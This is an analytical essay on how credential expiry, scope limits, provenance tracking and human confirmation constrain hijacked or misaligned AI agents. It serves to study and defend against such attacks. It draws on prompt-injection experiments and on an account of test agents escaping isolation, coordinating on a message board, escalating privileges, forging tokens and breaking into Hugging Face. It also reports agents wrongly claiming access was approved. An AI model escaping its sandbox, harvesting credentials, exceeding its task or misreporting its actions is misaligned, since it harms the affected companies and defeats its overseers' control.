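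The models made 2,054 requests outside their assigned tasks. The service carried out 1,649 of these under the broad token and none under the narrow ones. The zero is almost guaranteed by the design, since the same list of permitted actions defined both the violations and what the narrow tokens allowed. The 1,649 is more informative because it shows how often only a narrower scope would have kept a hijacked model from doing harm. Token lifetime played no part in the comparison.

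The nearest thing to a test of both limits is by Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*. They compared four ways of giving an agent permissions over 12 short simulated tasks, each with four to seven steps. At every step they counted the permissions that the agent held but did not need at that moment, and added up the counts:

excess = Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

*Aₜ* is the set of permissions the agent holds at step *t*, and *Pₜ* is the set that the step requires. A separate count covers permissions that the agent has finished using but still holds. For example, a refund agent that reads a ticket, looks up an order and then issues a refund no longer needs permission to read the ticket or look up the order by the last step.

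| How the agent gets its permissions | Average excess | Part left over after last use |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available, for the whole task | 117.3 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, for the whole task | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 |
| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 |

Granting only the permissions the task needed, instead of all those available, removed most of the excess but none of the permissions the agent had finished using. Only expiry removed those, so a narrow scope is no substitute for expiry.

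The researchers then gave a small model, Qwen2 7B, one email task: read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After the approved reply had gone out, the model received a fake delivery receipt with instructions to send a second email to an outsider. It tried to send that email in all 12 runs with the receipt. The second email went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired after the approved reply. The model completed its assigned task in every run.

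Expiry did stop the hijacked agent in this case, where a five-minute token would have failed, because the permission expired when the step ended rather than after a fixed time. But this depended on the receipt arriving just after the permission had expired. If an instruction had arrived before the approved reply, the permission would still have been active. The researchers also told the system in advance exactly which permission each step required, which a real issuer would have to work out. And no task used the same permission twice, whereas the refund agent needs permission to issue refunds again for almost every ticket, so a hijacked agent could wait until it next received that permission.

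A direct test would give a hijacked refund agent tokens that last one minute, five minutes or an hour and cover either 50 or 10,000 orders, with and without automatic renewal. At 20 refunds a second, the formula predicts that lifetime would matter only when the token covers 10,000 orders and the agent cannot renew it. Even then, a one-minute token would allow 1,200 improper refunds.

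## What expiry achieves when an agent can obtain new credentials

Expiry stops an agent only if the agent cannot get another working credential. The agent's software may renew the credential automatically, or the agent may find a different credential that still works or gain the power to issue credentials itself. A shorter lifetime has a different effect in each case.

| How the agent gets a new credential | Example with the refund agent | Effect of a shorter lifetime | What ends the access |
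|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal | It exchanges a refresh token for a new access token every 15 minutes | It renews more often | The issuer refuses to renew |
| Finding another credential | It reads an administrator's key in a shared folder | Fewer of the credentials it finds still work | The owners cancel every credential it found |
| Issuing its own | It copies the key that the shop's identity server uses to sign tokens | None | The shop replaces the signing key |

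Besides refusing a renewal, the issuer can cap the number of renewals, as in Artis's design. With five-minute tokens and at most 11 renewals, a task gets no more than an hour of access. But the shop gives the refund agent a new queue and a new grant every morning, so the cap doesn't limit the agent's total access across tasks.

Against an agent that searches for credentials, the value of a short lifetime depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose the agent finds credentials at random, at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and each one works for another *L* hours. On average it then holds λ × L working credentials, and the chance that it holds at least one at any given moment is

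1 − e^(−λL)

| Time each credential still works | Agent finds one an hour | Agent finds one every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 22% | 78% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 39% |

Five-minute credentials would therefore lock out the slower searcher 92% of the time. That figure no longer holds if the agent can keep reading the place where credentials are stored. If the shop's software writes each new administrator token to the same shared folder, the agent can pick up every replacement as it arrives, which in effect lets it renew its access.

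Expiry does not limit an agent that can issue its own tokens. A service accepts any token that carries the issuer's signature, so an agent with the signing key can create tokens with any scope and expiry time it chooses. An agent that is allowed to create accounts, or to request tokens for other programs, has a weaker form of the same power.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Agents used all of these routes in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

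Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. No outsider was steering them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

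The first misuse involved a shared credential that OpenAI had given the agents for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, so that they could download what their tasks required. In May, agents used it to leave notes for one another in the store. They did not need to exploit a flaw, because the credential let them write files as well as read them. Each new agent also received the credential when it started work, so the group kept its access when one agent's run ended.

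On 26 June, agents found a flaw in the function that renews Artifactory's tokens and used it to turn their ordinary access into administrator access. OAuth forbids widening a token's scope at renewal, but that protection depends on the software enforcing it correctly. The agents then created two administrator accounts, which would have outlasted the token.

OpenAI discovered the accounts on 5 July, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July it had a rebuilt version running, and new workloads did not contain the shared credential. Agents found another way through the store and were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Revocation is stronger than expiry because it cancels access at once, but here it kept the agents offline for only about two days, and for part of that time OpenAI had not yet restarted the tests.

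### Reach and lifetime of the credentials

Hugging Face runs its services on Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs across groups of machines called clusters. Each machine is called a node, and the programs on it run in units called pods. The agents collected several kinds of Kubernetes credentials, which differed greatly in what they allowed the agents to do.

One agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained temporary credentials for a node. It could read information about that node and its pod, but OpenAI reports that the system refused its requests to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets. Those requests failed because they exceeded the credentials' scope, not because the credentials had expired.

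Another agent had the service-account token of a worker program that processes datasets. Kubernetes issues these tokens so that programs can identify themselves. The token gave the agent read access to a secret used by Hugging Face's access broker, the service that controls connections to its clusters. With that secret, the agent could list about 54 clusters.

Accounts differ on how many clusters the agents entered. OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. Delinea, which sells identity security, says in *Every credential was a read* (2026) that the agent gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second and reached most of the others that trusted the same secret. Delinea's account is based on Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July. Hugging Face had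 given the broker one credential for all the clusters, and the company says that stealing it gave administrator rights on every one.

Giving each cluster its own credential would have helped only if Hugging Face had also stored the credentials separately, because the agents obtained 136 keys by reading a single stored object. One of those keys let machines join the company's private network.

The agents also took a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens and began to issue their own. Delinea notes that these forged tokens were short-lived. They would have complied with a policy of short lifetimes, and the agents could issue a new token whenever one expired. Delinea says the agents were seen using the forged tokens only to read their own private datasets, but OpenAI reports that an agent used one to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

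The same thing happened inside OpenAI on 13 July, when agents stole Artifactory's signing key and used it to create an administrator token. Six days later, in a separate test, agents running a different unreleased model found the key material in a readable part of the store and created a new administrator token. OpenAI observes that agents able to do this did not need to keep a program running on the target. Later that day, the agents took other credentials and used them to read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud secret storage. OpenAI treats this activity as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face.

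The table sets the lifetimes of some of these credentials beside what the agents could do with them.

| Credential | Lifetime | What the agents could do |
|---|---|---|
| Node credential held by the GPT-5.6 Sol agent | temporary | read its own node and pod |
| New service-account tokens that agents requested at Hugging Face | 24 hours | help to read stored secrets, including the 136 keys |
| Tokens that agents obtained for OpenAI's Artifactory on 9 July | one year | attempts to gain administrator rights failed |
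| Password for an internal Hugging Face database | no expiry | read that database |
| Signing key | until replaced | issue valid tokens at will |

The agents gained less from the one-year tokens than from the 24-hour ones. A password that never expired exposed only one database, while a signing key exposed everything that tokens signed with it could reach.

This comparison is uncontrolled because the credentials belonged to different systems at two companies, and different agents used them. Nobody repeated the attack with the same credential and a different lifetime. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent might have missed a way to get new credentials. Delinea reports that another agent used a node's identity to request the 24-hour service-account tokens in the table, which belonged to storage programs with far more privileges than the compromised worker.

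That second use of a node's identity means a credential can give more access than its own scope shows. Someone holding a credential that doesn't allow reading secrets may still be able to use it to request a token for a program that can read them. Working out what a credential permits therefore requires checking which tokens can be requested with it, and which further tokens can be requested with those. Limiting the refund agent's token to 50 orders would provide little protection if the agent could also ask the identity server for a token in the name of the shop's accounting software.

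### Where earlier expiry would have helped

The agents also used credentials that other people had left in public, and the case for short lifetimes is strong here. In May, one agent used a Hugging Face user token that was already exposed on the internet, and others later found six more. On 10 July, an agent found 14 in a public dataset, all still valid and with permission to write to the site. It posted them on the message board for other agents to use.

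If the tokens had lasted an hour, most or all would probably have been useless by the time the agent found them. Even a token issued at the moment of discovery would have expired long before the upload that began the intrusion, as OpenAI's timeline (in UTC) shows:

| Credential | Agents found it | Later step | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 user tokens | 10 July, 09:41 | upload of a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:35 | 19 hours |
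| Private network key | 11 July, 20:18 | an outside machine joins the network, 12 July, 22:59 | 27 hours |
| Code repository key | 11 July, 19:32 | agents download source code, 13 July, 00:50 | 29 hours |

The message board made delays like these more likely, because the agent that found a credential was often not the one that used it. Expiry works well against a thief who is slow to use a stolen credential, and the agents were in much the same position during the delay.

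It is less clear that earlier expiry would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. Anyone can open an account there and upload a dataset, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents were trying to create accounts the day the tokens appeared on the board. Without working tokens, the agents might have lost a few hours and then continued with their own accounts.

Once inside, the agents could also have replaced some expired credentials. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, they first used the private network key about an hour after reading it, to enrol a machine they had already compromised. If the key had expired within that hour, they could have gone back to the secret store for the next one.

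Tailscale, whose software ran the private network, blames the key's long life. It says the key was reusable and the agents enrolled 181 machines with it. The company argues that the key did not need to exist, and that one remedy is a vault that stores the long-lived credential and issues only short-lived ones. It adds that people tend not to use such vaults because they take a lot of work to set up. Tailscale sells a competing remedy, a broker that adds credentials to requests, but it is criticizing its own customers' normal practice, and the criticism seems fair. Reusability did at least as much damage as lifetime, though, because a single-use key would have admitted only one machine, however long it lasted.

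An agent could still have asked a vault like that for a new credential whenever it needed one, but only while it controlled the worker. A copied long-lived key works from anywhere and keeps working after defenders rebuild the machine it came from. With short-lived credentials, rebuilding the machine also stops the agent from getting new ones, and any copies stored elsewhere soon expire. Hugging Face had to invalidate credentials by hand as well as rebuild machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it rebuilt the compromised nodes, revoked and replaced the affected credentials, and then began a wider replacement of secrets as a precaution.

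The attack on Hugging Face also used compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to an OpenAI update reported by The Decoder. In the most notable case, agents found a leaked credential in a public archive of pasted text. It belonged to a customer of an online storage service that OpenAI does not name. The agents were using the account 45 minutes later, and they kept files and further stolen credentials in it until 13 July. A one-hour lifetime would have stopped them unless the owner had leaked the credential that same hour.

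### The pace of the attack

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July. That is nearly 108 hours, so the average was

17,600 actions ÷ 108 hours ≈ 163 actions an hour

or one every 22 seconds. On the busiest day, 11 July, noze gives a count of 7,677, which is about 320 an hour. Even then, the whole group of agents was acting a little more slowly than the slow refund agent in the previous section, which issued 360 refunds an hour on its own. Most of the actions also failed, as Fortune (2026) reports from Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face put more weight on how many routes the agents could test and how quickly they replaced the ones that failed.

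At the average pace, a 15-minute window would have contained about 41 actions and a five-minute window about 14. Most attempts failed, so only a few actions in either window would have succeeded.

The agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code in one worker to administrative access across several clusters. A one-hour token issued at the start would have needed replacing 12 times. Expiry has many chances to interrupt an attack that needs many steps, unlike the PocketOS deletion, in which one request did all the harm. If each agent had been limited to one short-lived credential with no way to get another, the 13-hour attack would very likely have failed.

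The agents got past those chances because each new credential helped them obtain the next, and some of the steps were fast. For example, one agent logged in to the internal database six minutes after gaining full control of a node. A five-minute limit on the password might have stopped that login, but only if the agent could not read the new password from the same place.

### Patience

A misaligned agent can pursue its goal across many tokens, because the goal persists after each one expires. The refund agent that approves everyone in its queue pays out $900 too much on the first day. If every day's queue is similar, it overpays by $27,000 over 30 days, even though no token lasts more than 15 minutes or covers more than 50 orders.

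The daily queue renews the agent's scope along with its token. In the harm model, the narrow scope caps the loss at $3,000 per queue, so the agent can pay out up to $90,000 if nobody notices for 30 days. The shop's best protection against such slow misuse is to detect it sooner, and a one-minute token would not help with that.

OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task, and that they were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board.

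The agents could also delay an action. One that found the key to Hugging Face's code repositories flagged it for later use. On 13 July, agents had an attack on Artifactory ready at 03:06 but waited for a signal from other agents and carried it out at 08:46. A one-hour token obtained at 03:06 would have expired by then. This shows that agents can keep pursuing a goal after credentials expire or are revoked. It doesn't show an agent timing its actions around a token's expiry, as the delays seem to have come from coordination between agents.

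A hijacked agent depends on the text steering it. If the shop starts a new session for each ticket, with no memory of the last one, the hidden instructions disappear when the session ends. If the token also expires then, neither the attacker's instructions nor the access they relied on carries over to the next ticket.

But the attacker can send another ticket, which the agent will open with a fresh token. If each doctored ticket has a 5% chance of steering the agent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

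1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Planted text may also survive the session, as it did when Zenity's researchers wrote instructions into agents' long-term memory. An agent that reads such instructions at the start of every session is about as persistent as a misaligned one, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more.

The agents at OpenAI fell between hijacked and misaligned. They counted as misaligned because no outsider chose their goal, but many took it up only after reading what other agents had written. Wijk and colleagues followed 533 agents that were active on the board while the attack was growing, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help their peers.

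The board affected a newly started agent much as a doctored ticket would. Many of the agents that led the attack had finished their runs by the morning of 12 July, but others could still read their messages on the board. Cancelling credentials would not have removed those messages. When OpenAI's staff cleaned up on 20 July, they deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried the messages.

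## Whether a check can tell misuse from the assigned task

Suppose a customer whose $60 order arrived intact asks for an invoice, and the ticket contains hidden text stating that the returns desk has approved a full refund. The order, number 2213, is in today's queue, and the agent's token is valid and covers it. The refund would match the $60 the customer paid and go back to the same card. If a separate program authorizes each refund, it receives the same request to refund $60 on order 2213 as it would if the parcel had arrived crushed.

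Narrow scope and per-call authorization both depend on someone or something deciding what the task requires, which no token format can do by itself. The agent has read the task instructions, but if it has been hijacked, its account of the task comes partly from the attacker. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats deciding what a task requires as the unresolved part of the problem. An instruction like "triage these tickets" gives a goal but no list of permitted operations, recipients or limits, so the model fills those in.

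*OAuth Mission* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, would tie an agent's tokens to a task that someone has approved. According to the draft, this does not evaluate individual actions, and an agent that takes consequential actions on its own needs a second layer of checks while it runs.

### Deriving permissions from the task

In the experiment described earlier, Hagverdiyev's narrow tokens stopped every request outside the task, but the researcher had supplied the permitted actions for all 128 scenarios. In deployment, the token issuer would have to derive those actions from the user's request.

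In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) tested a design that checks an agent's requests against the assigned task without relying on the agent to describe that task. A trusted proxy captures the user's request and passes it to the credential issuer. When the agent asks for a tool, a language model at the issuer compares the tool's name and description with the user's words and answers yes or no. A hijacked agent can still ask for more access than the task needs, but it cannot change the user's request that the issuer checks against.

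The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge and generated tasks from the tools of 12 real servers. Half of the test requests were for tools that the task needed and half for tools that it did not. The reported precision and recall imply these error rates:

| Tools the task needs | Needed tools refused | Unneeded tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 7% |
| 2 | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 43% | 13% |

A task can stall if the judge refuses any tool it needs, so the risk rises with the number of tools needed. If each of three tools has a 57% chance of approval, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.57³ ≈ 81%, and El Helou and colleagues report a combined rate of 78%. Much of the difficulty came from how the tasks were worded. On a public set of tasks that tend to spell out each step, the judge refused only 14% of the needed tools in three-tool tasks, although it approved about a fifth of the unneeded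 ones.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But even a model that made no mistakes about which tools a task needs would not stop the refund on order 2213, because handling refund tickets requires the refund tool.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, derive the expected values as well as the tools. Suppose a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Their system, PAuth, works as follows:

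1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it, and each service involved receives a copy.
2. At each service, a language model translates the task into a short program. It sees the task and the list of tools but no web pages or emails, so an attacker has nowhere to plant instructions for it.
3. Ordinary code extracts the call that the service should expect, with a formula for each value. The researchers call this a natural-language slice. Chase's slice is a payment to Citi of the balance divided by four, provided the balance is over $1,000.
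4. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure together with a record of where it came from.
5. Chase checks the signature and calculates $300 for itself. If the agent asks to pay $301, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them by changing a value, using a different tool or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. When the task wording stated every value, it let all 100 tasks run without interrupting the user, including 26 that took at least five calls. With the original wording, it let only 71 run without interruption. The other 29 left details unspecified, such as which channels a new colleague needed to join, so PAuth asked the user.

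These results are far better than El Helou and colleagues', but the tasks were easier to translate. El Helou and colleagues instructed their task generator not to ask for tools directly, whereas Sharma and colleagues rewrote vague tasks until they were unambiguous. The 634 calls are also weak evidence about subtle misuse, because the researchers built each one to contradict the task.

Whether PAuth would stop the refund on order 2213 depends on how the shop words the task. The shop could tell the agent to refund each queued order that the delivery company has recorded as damaged, up to the price of the damaged item. The payment service could then require a signed delivery record, which order 2213 lacks. If the shop instead told the agent to refund customers with a justified complaint, no formula could capture "justified". PAuth represents such a judgement with a placeholder that no value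 can match, so an employee would have to confirm every refund.

Even when the task is clear, there may be no single smallest permission for it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For about 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones, at least two sets of permissions were sufficient and neither contained the other. For example, an agent that has to read a project's details in Google's BigQuery database service can use either a permission that covers 286 operations, including some that change data, or a read-only one that covers 565 operations across 27 services. The better choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about damage or disclosure. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the percentages do not show how often working agents face this choice.

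Xu also had six frontier models choose among such permissions. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a set that contained no smaller sufficient set. But in 22.1%, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

Some developers let an agent decide what access to grant. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training a main agent to give each of its helper agents only the tools and files needed for its part of the job. In one example, the agent had to check a reported boundary change against satellite images, survey data and legal documents. The trained agent granted much narrower access than the untrained one and still completed the task. Narrower access limits the damage a hijacked helper can do, but an attacker who hijacks the main agent can influence the permissions it grants.

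Deriving the scope once may not be enough either. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, concludes that delegation also needs rules for maintaining a scope as the work changes. For the customer with two broken parcels, for example, the second order becomes part of the task only after the agent has read the ticket.

### Agents that approve access for outsiders

A website normally asks an account's owner to press a button before giving an outside program access to the account. A browser agent working in the owner's signed-in session can press that button itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested whether text on a web page could lead agents to do so.

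In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page about a billing export. A two-sentence note on the page presented an outside program's access request as a step in the work. In the other, the user asked the agent to complete any outstanding setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside web address to receive the account's billing events. The table shows how many runs ended with the unauthorized action completed.

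| Defence | Action | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approving access | 45 of 45 | 8 of 8 |
| None | Registering the address | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Instruction to the model | Approving access | 7 of 10 | not tested |
| Check at the service | Approving access | 0 of 45 | 0 of 8 |
| Check at the service | Registering the address | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

The instruction was that only the user's task could authorize a grant and that the model should not trust text on web pages. The check at the service enforced the same policy in ordinary code. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the task authorized, either a particular program and account or a particular web address, and refused everything else. The agents still sent the unauthorized request in all 70 runs with the check, and often tried again after a refusal. The check allowed the action in all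 73 runs where the user's task had named it.

The models differed more when the task and the page disagreed on one detail. The user asked the agent to approve access to one account, but the page requested access to another with a similar name. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the wrong account in all five runs, while GPT-5.5 did so in none of its eight runs.

The wording of the test pages also affected the results. With the same instruction, seven in ten attacks succeeded on the neutral pages, compared with one in ten on an earlier version that marked the planted note as untrusted and used standard consent wording. A test with helpful labels can therefore make an instruction look much safer than it is. Hossen used one planted note per scenario in the main tests, so the 100% success rate without a defence may not hold for other wordings. An older model, GPT-5.4, approved access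 in four of ten runs on the labelled pages.

A short-lived session would not have undone the harm, because the outsider keeps access after the agent's session ends. The check at the service prevented the harm, but it needed a correct list. Hossen's program for extracting the list recognized only two fixed forms of request and treated every other task as authorizing nothing. A program that handled ordinary requests would make mistakes, as El Helou and colleagues' judge did.

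### Tracing where a value came from

Another approach is to record the origin, or provenance, of each piece of data an agent uses. This approach is often compared with two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Progent. CaMeL separates the planning of a task from the processing of outside text, and restricts where data from that text may go. Progent checks an agent's tool calls against written rules, which might forbid emailing outsiders without a manager's approval.

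Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, argue that CaMeL is too coarse because it judges each call as a whole. If a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to a manager, the page has to influence the email's text but should not influence who receives it. Their system, PACT, gives each value in a call a role, such as content, destination or command, and sets a minimum trust level for each role. It tracks each value's trust level from step to step. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the lower of their trust levels, so passing an attacker's text through several tools does not make it trusted.

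A provenance check, which looks at where the values in a call came from, can catch misuse that neither expiry nor scope would stop. Suppose hidden text in one ticket tells the agent to refund a different customer's order. That order is also in the queue and the refund is no more than its price, so the token permits the refund until it expires. The provenance check can refuse it because the order number came from a customer's message instead of the shop's queue software.

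Fan and colleagues compared the systems on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, using 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacks. The table shows results for the three strongest models they tested. No attack succeeded against CaMeL or PACT on these models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | 1 of 27 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
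| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 of 27 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 27 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

With GPT-4o-mini, PACT stopped three attacks but completed 13 fewer of the 97 tasks. CaMeL stopped the same three and completed 28 fewer. Those losses are hard to justify unless the attacks are very damaging, and the models resisted most of the attacks even without these defenses.

Many of PACT's errors come from wrong labels. When the researchers supplied correct labels, PACT made no mistakes on 17 scenarios designed to mix trusted and untrusted data. On 20 real tools, its automatic labelling got the role right 87.1% of the time and the origin right 77.4%.

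Newer systems reduce ordinary task completion less. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to turn the user's request into a list of permitted tools, sources for each value, and budgets. A program with fixed rules then checks every call. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, this cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to zero and the share of ordinary tasks completed by 2.0 percentage points. If a legitimate step needs a permission missing from the list, a separate model can review the request and add it. This keeps the agent useful but gives an attacker another model to try to manipulate.

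*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang and Li, 2026) describes a system that compares where each value should come from, given the task, with where it actually came from. With GPT-4o, the system cut attack success on AgentDojo from 40% to 1% while completing 76% of tasks. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, attack success fell from 39% to 2%, but the agent completed only 51% of tasks. These figures do not show which of the two systems is better, because the models and the success rates without a defence were different.

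### Claims the agent cannot verify

The refund on order 2213 would pass a check like PACT's. The order number comes from the queue, the amount from the shop's price records and the card from the payment service. Only the reason for the refund comes from the attacker. A stricter rule could prevent anything in a ticket from influencing the decision to pay, but the agent could then hardly issue refunds, since it considers them in response to customers' messages.

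Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) discuss an almost identical case in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, where an email requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email may contain no suspicious command, and whether the request is legitimate depends on whether that claim is true. They argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

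The proof compares two situations in which the agent has the same information. In one the approval is real, and in the other an attacker has invented it. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability *p* in both. It pays the attacker with probability *p* and refuses the honest customer with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing either error raises the other by the same amount.

Suppose 20 customers each say that the returns desk approved a $60 refund by phone, and two of them are lying. The agent overpays by $120 if it believes all of them, and withholds $1,080 owed to the 18 honest customers if it believes none. It can tell the two groups apart if it can read the returns desk's call log and customers cannot write to that log. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can resolve such cases, and the proof does not establish that indistinguishable pairs always exist. They expect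 these pairs to become more common as agents work more independently, because each method of verification covers only some of the claims an attacker can make.

In their experiments, false context often led AI agents to take unauthorized actions. A user had asked an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read and summarize messages. An attacking model wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a reply, and revised them after each failure. The assistant sent an unauthorized email in 96.7% of cases with the revised emails, compared with 0.67% with the originals. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user. Without further changes, the best of these emails also worked in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

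Software that looks for planted instructions does poorly at detecting false claims of authorization. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two Meta detectors on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In half of the emails, that clause claimed an authorization the user had not given. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Agents also misjudged their authority when nobody was attacking them. In one test, a colleague's email combined a request the user had authorized with an unauthorized request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 carried out both requests in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%.

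Seeing earlier legitimate requests also helped. Without any history, three models carried out 30% to 36% of requests that went beyond what the user had delegated. With a history of permitted requests, that rate fell to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only to about 24% for the other two. Starting a new session for each refund ticket clears out hidden instructions, but it may also remove examples that help the agent recognize an unusual request.

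A signed record of who delegated the task does not solve this problem. *HDP*, the delegation protocol mentioned earlier, signs a record of a person's approval and of each handover between agents, so nobody without the issuer's key can forge or alter an entry. But hidden text can lead a legitimate agent to add a genuine entry that misdescribes what it is doing, for example by recording the payment on order 2213 as a refund for damaged goods. The signature would be valid, and the protocol's designer acknowledges that HDP alone cannot detect the false description. The record is still useful to an investigator, because an action with no entry would stand out.

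### When the agent is the source of the goal

Systems like PACT check for untrusted data in places where it should have no influence, but a misaligned agent can do harm using only trusted data. If the refund agent pays all 50 customers to close their tickets quickly, every order number, amount and card comes from the shop's own systems, so PACT would allow the 15 refunds that customers were not owed. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that PACT does not cover a model that calls a dangerous tool with trusted values, or one that puts harmful material in a field meant for content.

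PAuth is more useful here because it requires evidence for an action instead of looking for signs of tampering. Sharma and colleagues assume the agent is untrustworthy, so PAuth doesn't depend on why the agent departs from the task. If the payment service requires a signed record of damage, it will refuse the 15 undeserved refunds whether the agent is following hidden text or just trying to close tickets. The same approach might well have saved PocketOS's database. A routine job in a test system is unlikely to imply deleting a production volume, so Railway would have asked Crane before deleting it.

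An agent that can edit the delivery records can get around this protection by creating the evidence it needs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also attacked the services themselves, and a check inside a compromised service offers little protection. A more fundamental limit is that many tasks depend on the agent's own judgement. Nobody specifies a coding agent's code line by line, so a service cannot derive the correct lines from the request, and a misaligned agent can hide harm in the work it was asked to produce.

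### Human confirmation

Most of these designs require a person to decide when software cannot determine whether to allow a call. PAuth does this whenever a call does not match the task. The case for human review is strongest when an action cannot be undone, because a mistaken approval may have permanent effects, which is worse than the delay from a mistaken refusal.

People are not very reliable at telling misuse from the assigned task. Even with the clearest screen in the approval study described earlier, Hossain and colleagues' reviewers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. Confirmation would still stop the other three-quarters, which makes it worthwhile for a deletion or a large payment. If two people reviewed each request independently and both had to approve it, about 6% of unsafe requests would get through (0.242² ≈ 0.059), but only about 74% of legitimate requests would, down from 85.8%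 with one reviewer.

Two reviewers are not independent if both rely on the agent's explanation, and a hijacked agent can pass the attacker's request on to them. In 49 of the 53 runs in which Hossen's check refused to grant access, the agent's final report listed approving the access as a next step for the reader. In two others, it wrongly said that the access had been approved. A user who followed the advice would have approved the access that the service had refused to let the agent grant. Hossen recommends that the service report its decision directly to the user, and that nobody treat the agent's summary as independent of the pages it has read.

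Users also become less attentive as prompts add up. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls, often with intermediate figures that the user had never seen. PAuth has the user review the task once, then prompts again only for calls that do not match it. Prompts are therefore rarer and more likely to deserve attention, but the user has to read the original task carefully.

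Confirmation would probably have worked well at PocketOS. Crane would have seen a single question about deleting a production database during a routine job, and the mismatch would have been hard to miss. Refunds are harder to check because there are many of them and they look alike. An employee who sees only an order number, an amount and a card has no reason to refuse the $60 refund on order 2213. To catch it, the employee would have to ask the returns desk or look at the delivery record, neither of which the customer can alter by writing a ticket.
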